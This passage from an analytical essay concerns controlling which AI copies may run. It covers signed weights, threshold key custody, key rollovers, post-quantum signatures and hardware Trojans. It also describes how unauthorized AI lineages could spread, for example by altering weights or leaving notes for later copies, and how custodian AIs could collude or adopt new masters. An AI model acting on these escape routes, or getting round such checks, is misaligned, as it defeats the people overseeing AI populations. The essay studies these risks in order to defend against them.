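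The same calculation applies to AI copies. Suppose one new copy in a thousand has an alteration that raises its R to 1.5. At R = 0.5, a breach leads to one further copy on average and has about a 0.06% chance of starting a lasting line of copies through such an alteration. At R = 0.9, it leads to nine further copies on average, and the chance is about 0.5%. After 100 breaches, the chance that at least one has started a lasting line is about 6% at R = 0.5 and 40% at R = 0.9. Defenders who have reduced R to 0.9 therefore still have good reason to reduce it further.

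*Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* models a poorly adapted pathogen that repeatedly enters the human population from an animal reservoir. Most of these introductions die out, but they continue until one line adapts. A leaked weights file could be a similar reservoir, because it can remain on a disk after the last running copy stops, and anyone who has it can start another copy on an unchecked chip.

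A line of copies may need several changes before R rises above 1. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* models a sequence of mutations in which R stays below 1 until the last one. If a copy at R = 0.9 needed two one-in-a-thousand alterations instead of one, and the first left R unchanged, the chance of sustained spread per breach would fall from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 22,000. This favours independent layers of protection, so that getting around one layer is not enough to raise R above 1.

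The most dangerous conditions are difficult to predict. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, modelled pathogens that evolve through several strains while spreading through a network of contacts. In their model, the riskiest contact pattern and route of adaptation depended on how easily the pathogen spread at the start. A network layout that contains one kind of AI copy well might therefore be a poor choice for another.

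People and AI systems can alter a copy on purpose, whereas biological mutations are random. For example, somebody could quantize an unauthorized model to half its size so that it fits on more of the unchecked machines. A copy could also leave notes telling later copies where to find those machines, which would raise R without changing the weights. An estimate of one useful alteration in a thousand could be far too low for a line of copies that was trying to improve.

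### Would supervisors notice?

In their work for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the related danger that something like a computer virus could arise among AI systems without anyone designing it. They think this could probably happen in favourable circumstances, but argue that an institution seeking stability could make it very unlikely. Error correction and frequent resets would leave few differences for selection to act on, and supervisors would notice if a fault seemed to be copying itself.

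The argument about error correction is strong. Even without error correction, a random change to a few weights would be unlikely to make a model better at finding hardware. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that errors are largely independent, which they consider fair for small hardware faults but not for events that damage many parts at once. Distant backups would protect against most of those events. However, error correction cannot stop deliberate changes, and an unauthorized line of copies could use it to preserve an alteration that worked.

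Their defense against deliberately designed viruses is to prevent anyone from building them. This assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power that can watch everyone outside its control, if necessary by assigning one loyal AI system to each person or untrusted AI. They add that a watcher may not understand what a more capable system is doing, so the institution might have to prohibit any AI more advanced than its own.

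Supervision and resets also reach only the machines the institution knows about. Nobody would supervise or reset an unauthorized copy on an unlisted chip. The institution would have to find the copy through its effects, such as electricity use or network traffic, or prevent unlisted chips from existing.

The supervisors could be a weak point. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that information that corrupts an AI system might also corrupt the systems testing it. They reply that a few unaffected testers would be enough to raise the alarm and have all the affected systems reset. But it is less likely that any testers will remain unaffected if they all come from the same master version and have seen the same information.

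## Who holds the signing keys, and for how long can they be kept safe?

Anyone who steals the approver's signing key can approve any weights, and every chip will accept them. The chips would all be working correctly, so inspecting them would not reveal the theft. If the key is lost instead, approved versions keep running, but the approver can never sign a corrected one. If version 8 then turns out to have a dangerous flaw, its operators can only keep running it, return to an earlier approved version, or stop.

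Keeping more copies of a signing key protects against loss but makes theft more likely. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen, independently of the others. With ten copies, the chance of losing them all in one year is negligible, but the chance that a thief gets at least one is almost 10%.

Tools for signing models leave key management to the publisher. The OpenSSF tool works with ordinary key pairs, self-signed certificates or Sigstore (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*).

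### Sealed devices and witnesses

Organisations usually keep important signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed device that creates a key and signs with it internally, so the key never has to appear on an ordinary computer. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) describes the HSMs that guard one of the internet's most important keys. These devices never connect to a network, and they can destroy the key if they detect tampering. Staff switch them on only under strict procedures.

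A hardware security module (HSM) makes a key hard to copy, but it signs whatever an authorized operator submits, so a dishonest operator can get altered weights signed without stealing the key. The rules about who may operate the device therefore matter as much as its physical protections.

The best-documented rules are those for the root key of DNSSEC, the system of signatures that protects the Domain Name System (DNS). DNS turns internet names into numerical addresses, and DNSSEC lets the servers that look up addresses, called resolvers, detect forged answers. The chain of signatures ends at a single root key that resolvers worldwide must already trust. IANA, the part of the internet's naming organisation ICANN that looks after this key, uses it at ceremonies held about four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. At a typical ceremony, the root key signs the working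 keys that do the everyday signing for three months. An approver of AI models could also use a root key to sign short-lived working keys, so that a thief who stole a working key could use it only until it expired.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to be present to activate an HSM and to stay while it is active. None of them may work for IANA, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records. Each officer controls a smartcard in a safe deposit box with two locks. IANA keeps one key and the officer keeps the other, according to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021). IANA sets the PIN on every smartcard to 11223344 and publishes it in the policy, so the protection comes entirely from the locked boxes and the people in the room.

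Under the same policy, IANA guards against losing the root key by storing encrypted backups at two sites. It divides the key that decrypts them among seven other outsiders, any five of whom can restore it. Each of them must prove every year that they still have their share. If couriers lose track of a backup while distributing a new root key, IANA must treat that key as compromised and never use it.

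Witnesses can confirm that everyone followed the script, but they cannot see inside the HSM. A hidden flaw in the device could leak the key even if the ceremony is carried out correctly.

### Replacing a key that the whole internet trusts

IANA has replaced the root key twice. It first did so in October 2018, after postponing the change from 2017, according to Wessels and Arends in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. The second replacement took place on 11 October 2026.

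According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, IANA generated the new root key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, 21 months before the switch. It plans to revoke the old key in January 2027. Resolvers that update automatically accept a new root key only if the current one has signed it and they have seen it for at least 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that a thief who used a stolen root key to introduce a false successor would have to keep control for more than a month, and that somebody would probably notice.

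On 15 October, ICANN announced that it had completed the switch as planned and was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports no known major disruption but mentions two complaints. One administrator said servers with older versions of Ubuntu Linux could no longer look up signed domains, which delayed email. A router owner said the device's firmware contained only the old key.

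If a resolver misses a key change, its owner can install the new key by hand or turn off the signature check. A chip that controls which AI copies may run could not allow either, so if it missed the change, it might be unable to run new models.

### Any five of nine

The approver can reduce the risks of theft and loss together by dividing the key. A common method hides a secret number k in a curve,

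f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴,

where the other four coefficients are random. Nine holders each receive one point on the curve, f(1) to f(9). Any five points determine the curve and therefore k, its value at x = 0. Four points reveal nothing, because some curve passes through them for every possible k. (Real systems use arithmetic with remainders, which prevents a thief from narrowing down the value.)

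If the holders had to reassemble the secret key k whenever they wanted to sign, a thief could steal it from the computer where they did so. A threshold signature avoids this by having each holder use a share to compute part of a signature. Five parts combine into a signature that any chip can check with the ordinary public key, and the whole secret key never exists in one place. For the DNSSEC root, by contrast, the three officers unlock a device that contains the entire key.

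Holders can renew their shares without changing the public key. They add another random curve whose value at x = 0 is zero, which changes every share but leaves k the same. Old shares can't be combined with new ones, so a thief who stole two shares last year and three this year cannot sign anything.

Suppose each of the nine holders independently has a 1% chance per year of being compromised, and they renew their shares every year. The chance that a thief gets at least five shares in one year is

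Σ C(9, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99⁹⁻ʲ for j = 5 to 9 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸,

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of nine. That is about 1.2 in 100 million per year. Over a million years, the total is still only about 1%. Without renewal, stolen shares would accumulate, and a thief would have an even chance of holding five after 69 years.

The choice of five also balances the risk of theft against the risk of loss. The table assumes that each holder has a further 1% chance per year of losing a share, and that the other holders replace lost shares at each renewal.

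| Shares needed to sign | Yearly chance that a thief can sign | Yearly chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 2.8 trillion |
| 5 of 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 82 million |
| 7 of 9 | 1 in 2.8 trillion | 1 in 12,000 |

Renewal works only if the holders destroy their old shares and remove any intruder from their computers. Five old shares from the same year still reveal k, and an intruder who remains in a holder's computer will also get the new share.

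This result assumes that the shares are exposed independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a single failure, such as a flaw in software that all nine holders use, exposes five or more shares. The yearly risk of theft is then about 1 in 10,000, some 8,000 times higher than before, and a thief has an even chance of getting the key within about 7,000 years. Adding holders would barely help if they had the same flaw. This is a particular concern when the holders are copies of one AI system.

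Key holders are more independent of one another if they buy their equipment from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to the links between AI facilities, requiring two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. IANA relied on one supplier for the HSMs that held the new root key it generated in April 2023. Nobody attacked the key, but IANA never used it because all of those HSMs were nearing the end of their manufacturer's support, as Wessels and Arends explain.

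### The stolen Microsoft key

Microsoft kept a signing key in service for too long, and in 2023 a hacking group associated with China, known as Storm-0558, used the stolen key to sign login tokens, which servers accept as proof of a user's identity. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558*.

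Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed its removal, according to the US government review covered in Duo's *CSRB Microsoft should refocus on security after cloud intrusion*. Microsoft had paused replacing such keys in 2021 after an outage, as Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached* also reports. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in the program that checked tokens let it open business and government accounts as well.

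Global Relay says that the US State Department noticed the intrusion in June 2023 and told Microsoft. When the review appeared in April 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key, according to Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024).

ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* recommends regular key replacement and automatic alerts about ageing keys. If the checking program had been built to reject Microsoft's key after a fixed date, nobody would have had to remember to remove it. A chip could also limit what each key may approve, so that someone who stole the key for a translation model could not use it to approve a model that manages data centres. The Microsoft case shows that such a limit helps only if the checking program enforces it correctly.

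### Making a thief publish

A signature forged with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one, so the approver needs another way to detect it. A transparency log is a public list of everything a key has signed. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. If chips accept a signature only with proof that it appears in the log, a thief has to publish each forgery before using it.

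The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash stands for the whole list. To prove that an entry belongs to a list of a million, the operator supplies only 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, one for each round of pairing. The chip combines them with the entry's own hash and checks that it reaches the same final hash. A dishonest operator could show chips one list and the public another, so independent witnesses have to compare and sign the final hashes.

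Sigstore's log already lets a company notice when somebody signs a model in its name. Stopping that model from starting also requires a delay, so chips might refuse any version whose log entry is less than a week old, which would give the approver a week to object. DNSSEC has a similar 30-day rule for new root keys. Urgent repairs would also have to wait a week unless the approver could shorten the delay, and someone who stole the signing key would try to use that exception too.

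Once the approver discovers a theft, it has to revoke the key by telling every chip to stop accepting it. This also blocks every genuine version signed with that key, because a thief can backdate a forgery. Versions listed in the log before the theft are probably genuine, so the approver can sign them again with a new key.

The approver also needs a separate way to authorize that new key. A thief could use the stolen key to name a successor first if the key had that power, and if only the old key could revoke itself, nobody could revoke it after losing it. One solution is a reserve key, kept by different people in a different place, that can only revoke the main key and name a new one. IANA plans to publish each new root key about two years before its first use, partly so that a replacement is available in an emergency.

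### Test keys and expired certificates

In July 2024 the security company Binarly disclosed PKfail, a mistake affecting hundreds of computer models. On a PC, secure boot depends on a "platform key" that the manufacturer is supposed to create and keep secret. The firmware supplier American Megatrends had provided sample keys for testing, with labels such as "DO NOT TRUST", and several large manufacturers sold computers that still contained them. The secret half of one of these keys had leaked into a public code repository, so anyone with administrator access to an affected computer could use it to bypass secure boot.

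Affected firmware had been on sale for about twelve years. Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem because each computer checked signatures correctly. A manufacturer of AI chips would need to compare the keys in finished chips with a list of forbidden keys, and someone outside the company would need to repeat the comparison.

Microsoft has had to replace a root of trust across far more machines. Most Windows PCs sold since 2012 use certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 to check the software that starts the computer. Those certificates expire between June and October 2026. Microsoft issued successors in 2023 and has been distributing them through Windows updates, but some PCs also need new firmware from their manufacturers, some of which no longer support those models.

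PCs that miss the key change generally still start, because their firmware does not enforce the expiry date. But they can't receive new security fixes for the start-up software, because Microsoft signs these with newer keys. In the DNSSEC change, by contrast, resolvers without the new key stopped working, and their owners noticed. AI chips that have to stop when they miss an update would fail the same way, so a botched key replacement could stop an entire AI population.

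### Signature schemes age

An approver who guards a secret key perfectly would still lose control of it if somebody could work it out from the public key. Today's common signature schemes prevent this by relying on calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse. In RSA, the public key includes the product of two enormous prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can compute the secret key. ECDSA, a newer scheme with shorter keys, relies instead on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve.

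In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently. Existing quantum computers are far too small and error-prone to do so for real keys, and nobody knows when a sufficiently large one will exist. Its owner could compute the private signing key from the public key, which is in every chip, without breaking into an HSM or bribing five holders.

A thief can store encrypted weights today and decrypt them in twenty years if a quantum computer can by then break the scheme protecting their keys. A signature scheme has to stay secure only while chips accept its signatures, so the approver can avoid the threat by replacing the scheme before a quantum computer can break it.

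NIST published two replacement standards in August 2024. One, called ML-DSA, rests on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A simplified version of such a problem is to find s from

b = As + e,

where A and b are public and s and e consist of small secret numbers. Without the errors e, this would be a routine set of linear equations. With them, nobody knows an efficient solution, even for a quantum computer. The other standard, SLH-DSA, rests only on hash functions. To sign a single bit in the simplest scheme of this type, the approver publishes the hashes of two random numbers in advance and later reveals the first number for a 0 or the second for a 1. Anyone can check the revealed number against its hash, but nobody can work out the other number. SLH-DSA combines many such one-time signatures under one public key.

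A copy-authority system already relies on hash functions to identify weights, so SLH-DSA adds little that could fail. The lattice problems are newer as a basis for signatures, and newer schemes can be broken suddenly. Rainbow, another signature scheme, had reached the final round of NIST's competition when Ward Beullens showed in 2022 that a laptop could break its lowest security level in a weekend. Chips could require two signatures based on unrelated problems, so that a forger would have to break both.

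The size of quantum-resistant signatures is a serious obstacle for DNSSEC but hardly matters for AI models, whose weights can take up a terabyte. An ECDSA signature takes up 64 bytes, compared with at least 2,420 for ML-DSA and 7,856 for SLH-DSA, and DNS answers should ideally fit into 1,232 bytes. Root.cz's *Výzvy při nasazení postkvantových algoritmů v DNSSEC* reports that Cloudflare began testing quantum-resistant signatures on its public resolver only in September 2026.

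Changing a signature scheme is slow even where the new signatures are small. ICANN acknowledges in its *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) that the DNSSEC root, which has used RSA since 2010, has no established way to change its signature scheme. It proposes to generate an ECDSA key in 2027, sign with both schemes for almost two years and finish destroying the old key in 2030. ECDSA will be as vulnerable to Shor's algorithm as RSA, so another change will have to follow.

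### Fixed or replaceable?

All of these remedies require changing the public key that chips trust, but making the key changeable is dangerous because a thief may be able to change it too. The maker can prevent this by fixing the key in silicon, but then no one can replace it to make repairs.

| What happens | Key fixed in silicon | Replaceable key |
|---|---|---|
| A thief tries to install their own public key | The attempt fails | It succeeds if the thief controls the update process |
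| A thief steals the signing key | Forgeries work until the owner scraps the chip | The approver can replace the key, but the thief may do so first |
| The approver loses the signing key | The chip never accepts a new version | A reserve key can restore control |
| Somebody breaks the signature scheme | Every chip is open to forgery | The approver can switch schemes if the chip supports another |

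A second key that authorizes replacements for the first has the same problem, since it too must be either fixed or replaceable. But the second key can be safer because its holders rarely use it. They can keep it offline, require more signatures, and publish every change a month before it takes effect.

A compromise is to build several public keys into the chip and let it retire them one at a time by irreversibly blowing fuses. With four keys and a replacement every three years, the keys would last twelve years. No outsider could add a fifth. But anyone who gained the power to retire keys could retire all four and permanently disable every chip, so that power needs its own threshold of approvals. The four keys should also use at least two unrelated signature schemes, because the start-up code that checks them can't be rewritten later.

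Petrie and Aarne expect AI chips to remain useful for leading work for only three or four years, so twelve years would probably be enough for one chip. Fixed keys are therefore tolerable if each new generation of chips comes with new ones. But the million-year figure for the 5-of-9 scheme would then cover only the holders' shares, not the choice of which keys to put into the chips. With a new generation every four years, somebody would make that choice 250,000 times in a million years.

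## Can a chip be trusted if its maker is not?

A chip's own checks cannot show that its maker was honest, because the maker built the circuits that run them. Someone independent of the maker has to examine the chip, and the result is only as reliable as that person and their instruments.

All the safeguards described so far depend on something the manufacturer supplied. Secure boot begins with read-only code and a public key that the maker fixed in the chip, and attestation relies on the maker's certificate. Dividing the signing key among nine holders would not help if a hidden circuit made the chip accept a second key. Thiergart and colleagues warn in the SL5 draft that anyone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism.

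A chip's "maker" is usually more than one company. Most chip designers own no advanced factory, so they send a foundry files describing the shapes on every layer of the chip, and the foundry manufactures it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that a single person with access to these files could alter them, and the foundry's normal process would build the change into the chips.

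### A change that appears in no source code

Software engineers met this problem first, with compilers, which translate human-readable source code into the executables that computers run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so each version builds the next. Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a compiler can pass a hidden change on to later versions in this way.

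He began with a harmless example. The C language lets programmers write "\v" for the vertical tab, a character with the code number 11. Somebody once had to put that number into the compiler's source. After that, the source could define "\v" as "\v", because the existing executable already contained the number and would copy it into the next version. Every later compiler therefore contained the number even though it no longer appeared in the source.

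Thompson then did the same with a backdoor. He altered the C compiler to add a password he knew whenever it compiled the Unix login program. A second alteration made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the compiler's source. Anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source would still get a corrupted one, with "no trace in source anywhere".

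Thompson warned that such changes become harder to detect at lower levels of a machine, and that a well-installed one in a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to find. He had read of the idea in Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 Air Force study of Multics, an earlier operating system.

### Compiling twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a test for this attack, developing an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Let A be the suspect compiler and s its published source, and suppose that A's makers say they built it by compiling s with A itself. The tester needs a second compiler, T, from an independent source. If c(s, X) is the executable that compiler X produces from s, the tester computes

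B = c(s, T), then C = c(s, B),

and compares C with A, bit for bit.

B and A will differ, because T translates source code in its own way. But if A contains no hidden change, both programs do what s specifies, so they produce the same output from the same input. Compiling s with B therefore produces a program, C, that is identical to A, since compiling s with A produces A. If A does contain a hidden change, B lacks it, because T built B from the clean source. C then lacks it too and does not match A.

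The test assumes that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input and that T handles the language correctly. Above all, T must not share A's hidden change. T can be slow or even malicious, as long as this doesn't affect the test. Wheeler proved the method formally and applied it to four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. A match shows only that the source accurately describes the executable, so somebody still has to check the source for malicious code.

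A developer could instead build everything with T and stop using A, but an attacker would then only need to corrupt T. With the comparison, the attacker has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. The defender can choose T at the last moment, write one in secret, or repeat the test with several. Wheeler notes that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the attacker needs to find only one weak point.

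A second compiler may not be fully independent of the first. Wheeler discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs that different people had written to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Two teams are unlikely to produce the same elaborate backdoor by accident, so the greater danger is that both compilers got it from a common source. For example, if T's makers had originally compiled it with A, A could have inserted the backdoor into T.

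### From compilers to circuits

Chip designers also write source code, which describes what a circuit should do. Design software translates it into a layout, and the foundry makes the chip from that layout. The design software runs on chips that earlier design software helped to produce, so in principle a hidden change could pass from one generation of chips to the next.

Wheeler thought in 2009 that this was far less likely than the software attack, because hardware tools usually work at a low level, where it is hard to recognise which part of a design to alter, and because there are easier ways to attack hardware. The first reason would be weaker if AI systems designed the chips, since those systems would need to understand the circuits.

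Wheeler's test can be extended to chips, but he found the comparison much harder. Executables can be compared bit for bit, but real chips have small defects, so an exact comparison would raise false alarms. The inspector also needs the correct layout, which the designer may not have. Foundries routinely adjust layouts without telling the designer, and contracts may forbid designers to see the details of parts licensed from other companies. A result for one chip also may not hold for the next, even if the foundry made both at the same time.

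### How small can a malicious change be?

Engineers call a hidden malicious circuit a hardware Trojan. In 2013 Georg Becker and three colleagues proposed one that adds no circuitry. It changes the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, in transistors already in the design. According to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, they tested the idea on the design of a random number generator from Intel's Ivy Bridge processors.

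Because the wiring looks as it should, they expected the change to go undetected by detailed optical inspection and by comparison with a "golden chip", one known to be good. In his conference slides, Becker (2013) asked how an inspector could get a golden chip, since a dishonest factory may have altered every chip it made.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues soon refuted the claim of invisibility in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), showing on a chip made for the purpose that both electron microscopes and focused ion beams can make the dopants visible. Dorschel and colleagues expect uniform images of this kind to be costly and difficult to get across a whole chip, so a careful inspector who used a cheaper method could miss such a change.

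Other Trojans add a little circuitry. Dorschel and colleagues cite A2, which Yang, Hicks and colleagues presented in 2016, as an example of how small and localised the addition can be.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. This is weak evidence that none existed, because few people were opening chips to look for them.

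### Comparing chips with their layouts

In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues tested how well an inspector could find small changes to a chip without knowing what or where they were. They had the original design files for four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. They could not alter the finished chips, so one of the team altered the design files, creating 40 small mismatches. The others took thousands of electron microscope images of the chips' lowest layers. An algorithm then compared the images with the files one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit that performs a simple logical operation, and a chip design combines huge numbers of them.

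Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the algorithm found 37 of the 40 changes. It found every change on the three older processes and missed three on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. It also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000. People can check 500 alarms by hand, but the same rate would produce about 1.7 million on a chip with five billion cells.

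Steffen Becker, another member of the team, hoped that cleaner images and better algorithms would catch the remaining changes. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in 2026 and found that these improvements would catch only some of the changes, because some cells with different functions look alike even in a perfect image.

They compared the cells' vias, the vertical metal contacts that appear as bright dots. To remove noise, they combined up to 50 images of each cell type into one pattern. They then scored every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, where a score of 1 meant that all the vias matched.

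| Process | Average similarity | Pairs with identical via patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 |

Most of the closest pairs had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. An attacker who swapped one for the other would reverse a logical decision without moving any wires. Dorschel and colleagues simulated this attack on a small open-source processor but did not manufacture the altered design. Changing two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, which could let software bypass secure boot.

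Their new detection method found all 40 of Puschner's changes, including the three that the earlier algorithm had missed, but it raised more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. It could not reliably detect swaps between the identical-looking cells, so they propose designing chips without the nine types of cell involved. When they redesigned the processor this way, its area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

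This remedy has to be in place before the chip is made, and it covers only swaps between cells from the same library. Dorschel and colleagues assumed an honest design and did not consider altered dopants. They also had only one 28-nanometre chip. They predict that the problem will worsen on finer processes, which leading AI chips use, but have not tested any.

### What the remedies take for granted

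Imaging a chip this way destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. A foundry prints the layers of a chip through masks, which work like stencils. A change in the masks appears in every chip made with them, so examining one chip could be enough to find it. But if the foundry made a second set of masks and used it for only 1% of its chips, inspectors would again need about 300 random chips to be fairly sure of finding an altered one. They would have to choose these chips after delivery, or the foundry could give them unaltered ones.

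Publishing the design gives inspectors something to compare the chip with. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend building the guarantee processor from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust. Outsiders can look for backdoors in such a design, but they need to be skilled and independent of its designers. They also need trustworthy software to turn the design into a layout, and a way to confirm that the foundry built that layout. Otherwise, the chip could contain a backdoor that is absent from the published design, just as Thompson's compiled program could contain one that was absent from its source code.

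Auditing is easier if the open part is small and separate. Petrie and Aarne note that spreading security circuits throughout an AI chip makes them harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest putting the guarantee processor in its own block, whose design the maker could publish while keeping the rest of the chip secret. The inspector would still have to establish that nothing in the secret part could interfere with the open block.

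A second supplier can help, depending on how the buyer combines the two. Suppose each supplier independently has a 1% chance of delivering compromised chips. A buyer who fills half a data centre with each brand has almost a 2% chance of getting some bad chips, although at least half the data centre will probably be sound. If every model instead has to pass checks on two devices, one from each supplier, an unsigned model can get through only if both devices are compromised, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. That chance would be much higher if both suppliers used the same foundry, which is a real possibility because three companies dominate the production of advanced processors.

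The flexHEG design could apply this principle to the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne argue that nobody has to trust what happens inside the chip, because the guarantee processor sits on its data path. A different company might be able to supply the guarantee processor, and the buyer would then have to trust that company and the seal that prevents data from taking another route.

The SL5 draft combines several of these remedies in its supply-chain rules. Each remedy depends on someone or something outside the suspected part of the supply chain.

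| SL5 rule | What it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Use several suppliers for critical components where feasible | Suppliers that do not share a foundry, design software or owner |
| Test a sample of AI chips before accepting them | Tests that happen to activate any hidden circuit |
| Inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically, for example with X-rays | Reliable instruments and a correct design to compare with |
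| Have chipmakers guard against tampering during design and manufacture | An honest chipmaker |
| Assess suppliers continuously and screen their developers | Investigators whom the suppliers cannot influence |
| Custom-build a component if the supply-chain risk is unacceptable | Honest staff, tools and a foundry |

The acceptance tests check that a chip keeps the host out of its memory, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned firmware. They would catch a missing or broken feature but probably not a deliberate backdoor. If a hidden circuit responded to only one 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers per second would need up to 585 years to find that number.

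Thiergart and colleagues also mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which could supply some components. Private companies can use the programme only if they are working for the government or have its cooperation. Users would have to trust government-approved foundries instead of a commercial foundry, and a rival state would have little reason to do so.

### Who inspects the microscope?

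An inspection can fail because somebody has corrupted the instruments. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that in the trial at Bell Labs, Thompson also altered the disassembler, a program for examining executables, so that it would not reveal his change. An electron microscope has the same weakness because a computer processes its images. A hidden change in that computer's software or chips could replace the picture of an altered cell with one of a correct cell.

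Testing the microscope on a chip with known changes would catch a crude fault, but a corrupted microscope could show the test chip correctly and falsify only the images of a particular product. The inspector could examine the microscope's computer with a second microscope, but that one would need checking too. Inspection therefore shifts the need for trust from the chip's maker to the inspector and the makers of the instruments, without ever removing it.

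Inspection can still be a large improvement, because different people can inspect the chips separately. Like the holders of a divided key, the inspectors must be unlikely to fail together. Two inspectors who use the same faulty image software could both miss the same altered chip. Two rival states would make good inspectors, since neither has much reason to hide the other's backdoor. Each would need its own microscopes, software and random sample of chips, along with a copy of the correct layout. A society whose chips, microscopes and inspectors all came from the same AI systems might have no independent pair of inspectors.

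Old equipment can provide some of this independence. Wheeler suggests running his compiler test on a much older operating system and a different type of processor. A computer built in 2010 is unlikely to contain a hidden change aimed at a chip designed 20 years later, so inspectors could use it to compare the images with the layout. They would still need a modern microscope to take the images, because many older microscopes can't resolve the tiny features on the newest chips.

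## What do the guarantees mean when AI systems run the chips, the factories and the keys?

When AI systems do all of this work, signed weights still protect a population from accidents, single deviant instances and small groups, but not from the instances that hold the signing keys, make the chips, keep the registry and inspect the hardware. They also cannot stop a population that controls all of these from adopting different masters.

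### Many rely on a few

With copy authority, a society mainly has to trust the custodians, rather than every instance, not to start unauthorized copies. If ten million instances are running and a thousand of them are custodians, testers can examine those thousand far more thoroughly than they could examine all ten million.

An AI civilization needs a reason to trust the custodians of the signing keys that does not depend on the signatures. Phone makers meet this condition easily because people hold their keys, and the signatures control only what phones run. In an AI civilization, the custodians are among the AIs that the signatures are supposed to restrain. It would be circular to trust the custodians because they run the approved master version, and to trust that version because the custodians approved it. Both may be trustworthy, but every signature would still be valid if neither were.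 Thompson's altered compiler created the same problem by passing a hidden change to each new version of itself.

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) contrasts two ancient views of this problem. The Roman poet Juvenal thought it useless to put wives under guard, because nobody could trust the guards either. Plato, writing some five centuries earlier, thought a city should be able to trust its guardians and that it was absurd to suppose they needed oversight. AI adds a further difficulty, because the guards may be copies of the AI systems they guard.

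### Who holds the keys and factories

What the guarantees mean depends on who the custodians are and what goes wrong. In the table, a lineage is all the instances that come from one master version and its successors. Each cell shows what signed weights still prevent, and why, assuming the chips work and nearly all of them have the check.

| What goes wrong | An outside party holds the keys and factories | Several AI lineages with different interests share them | One lineage holds them all |
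|---|---|---|---|
| A random error damages a weights file | A start from the damaged file, because its hash no longer matches | The same, because every lineage computes the same hash | The same, because the hash does not depend on anyone's aims |
| One instance deviates | Copying by that instance, because it has no key | Copying by that instance, even if it is a custodian, because one share cannot sign | The same, unless other copies have the same fault |
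| A minority forms a coalition | Copying by the coalition, unless it steals a key or finds unchecked chips | Copying by the coalition while it holds too few shares, because the other lineages have reason to refuse | The same while it holds too few shares, but the argument that won over its members may win over the rest |
| The custodians misuse their position | Nothing, because nobody else can block what the outsiders sign | Misuse by one lineage, because the others have to sign too | Nothing, because one lineage signs, builds and inspects |
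| The population wants different masters | The change, as long as the outsiders can run the factories without the population's help | A quick or one-sided change, because any lineage with enough shares can block it | Nothing lasting, because the population can sign new masters or build new chips |

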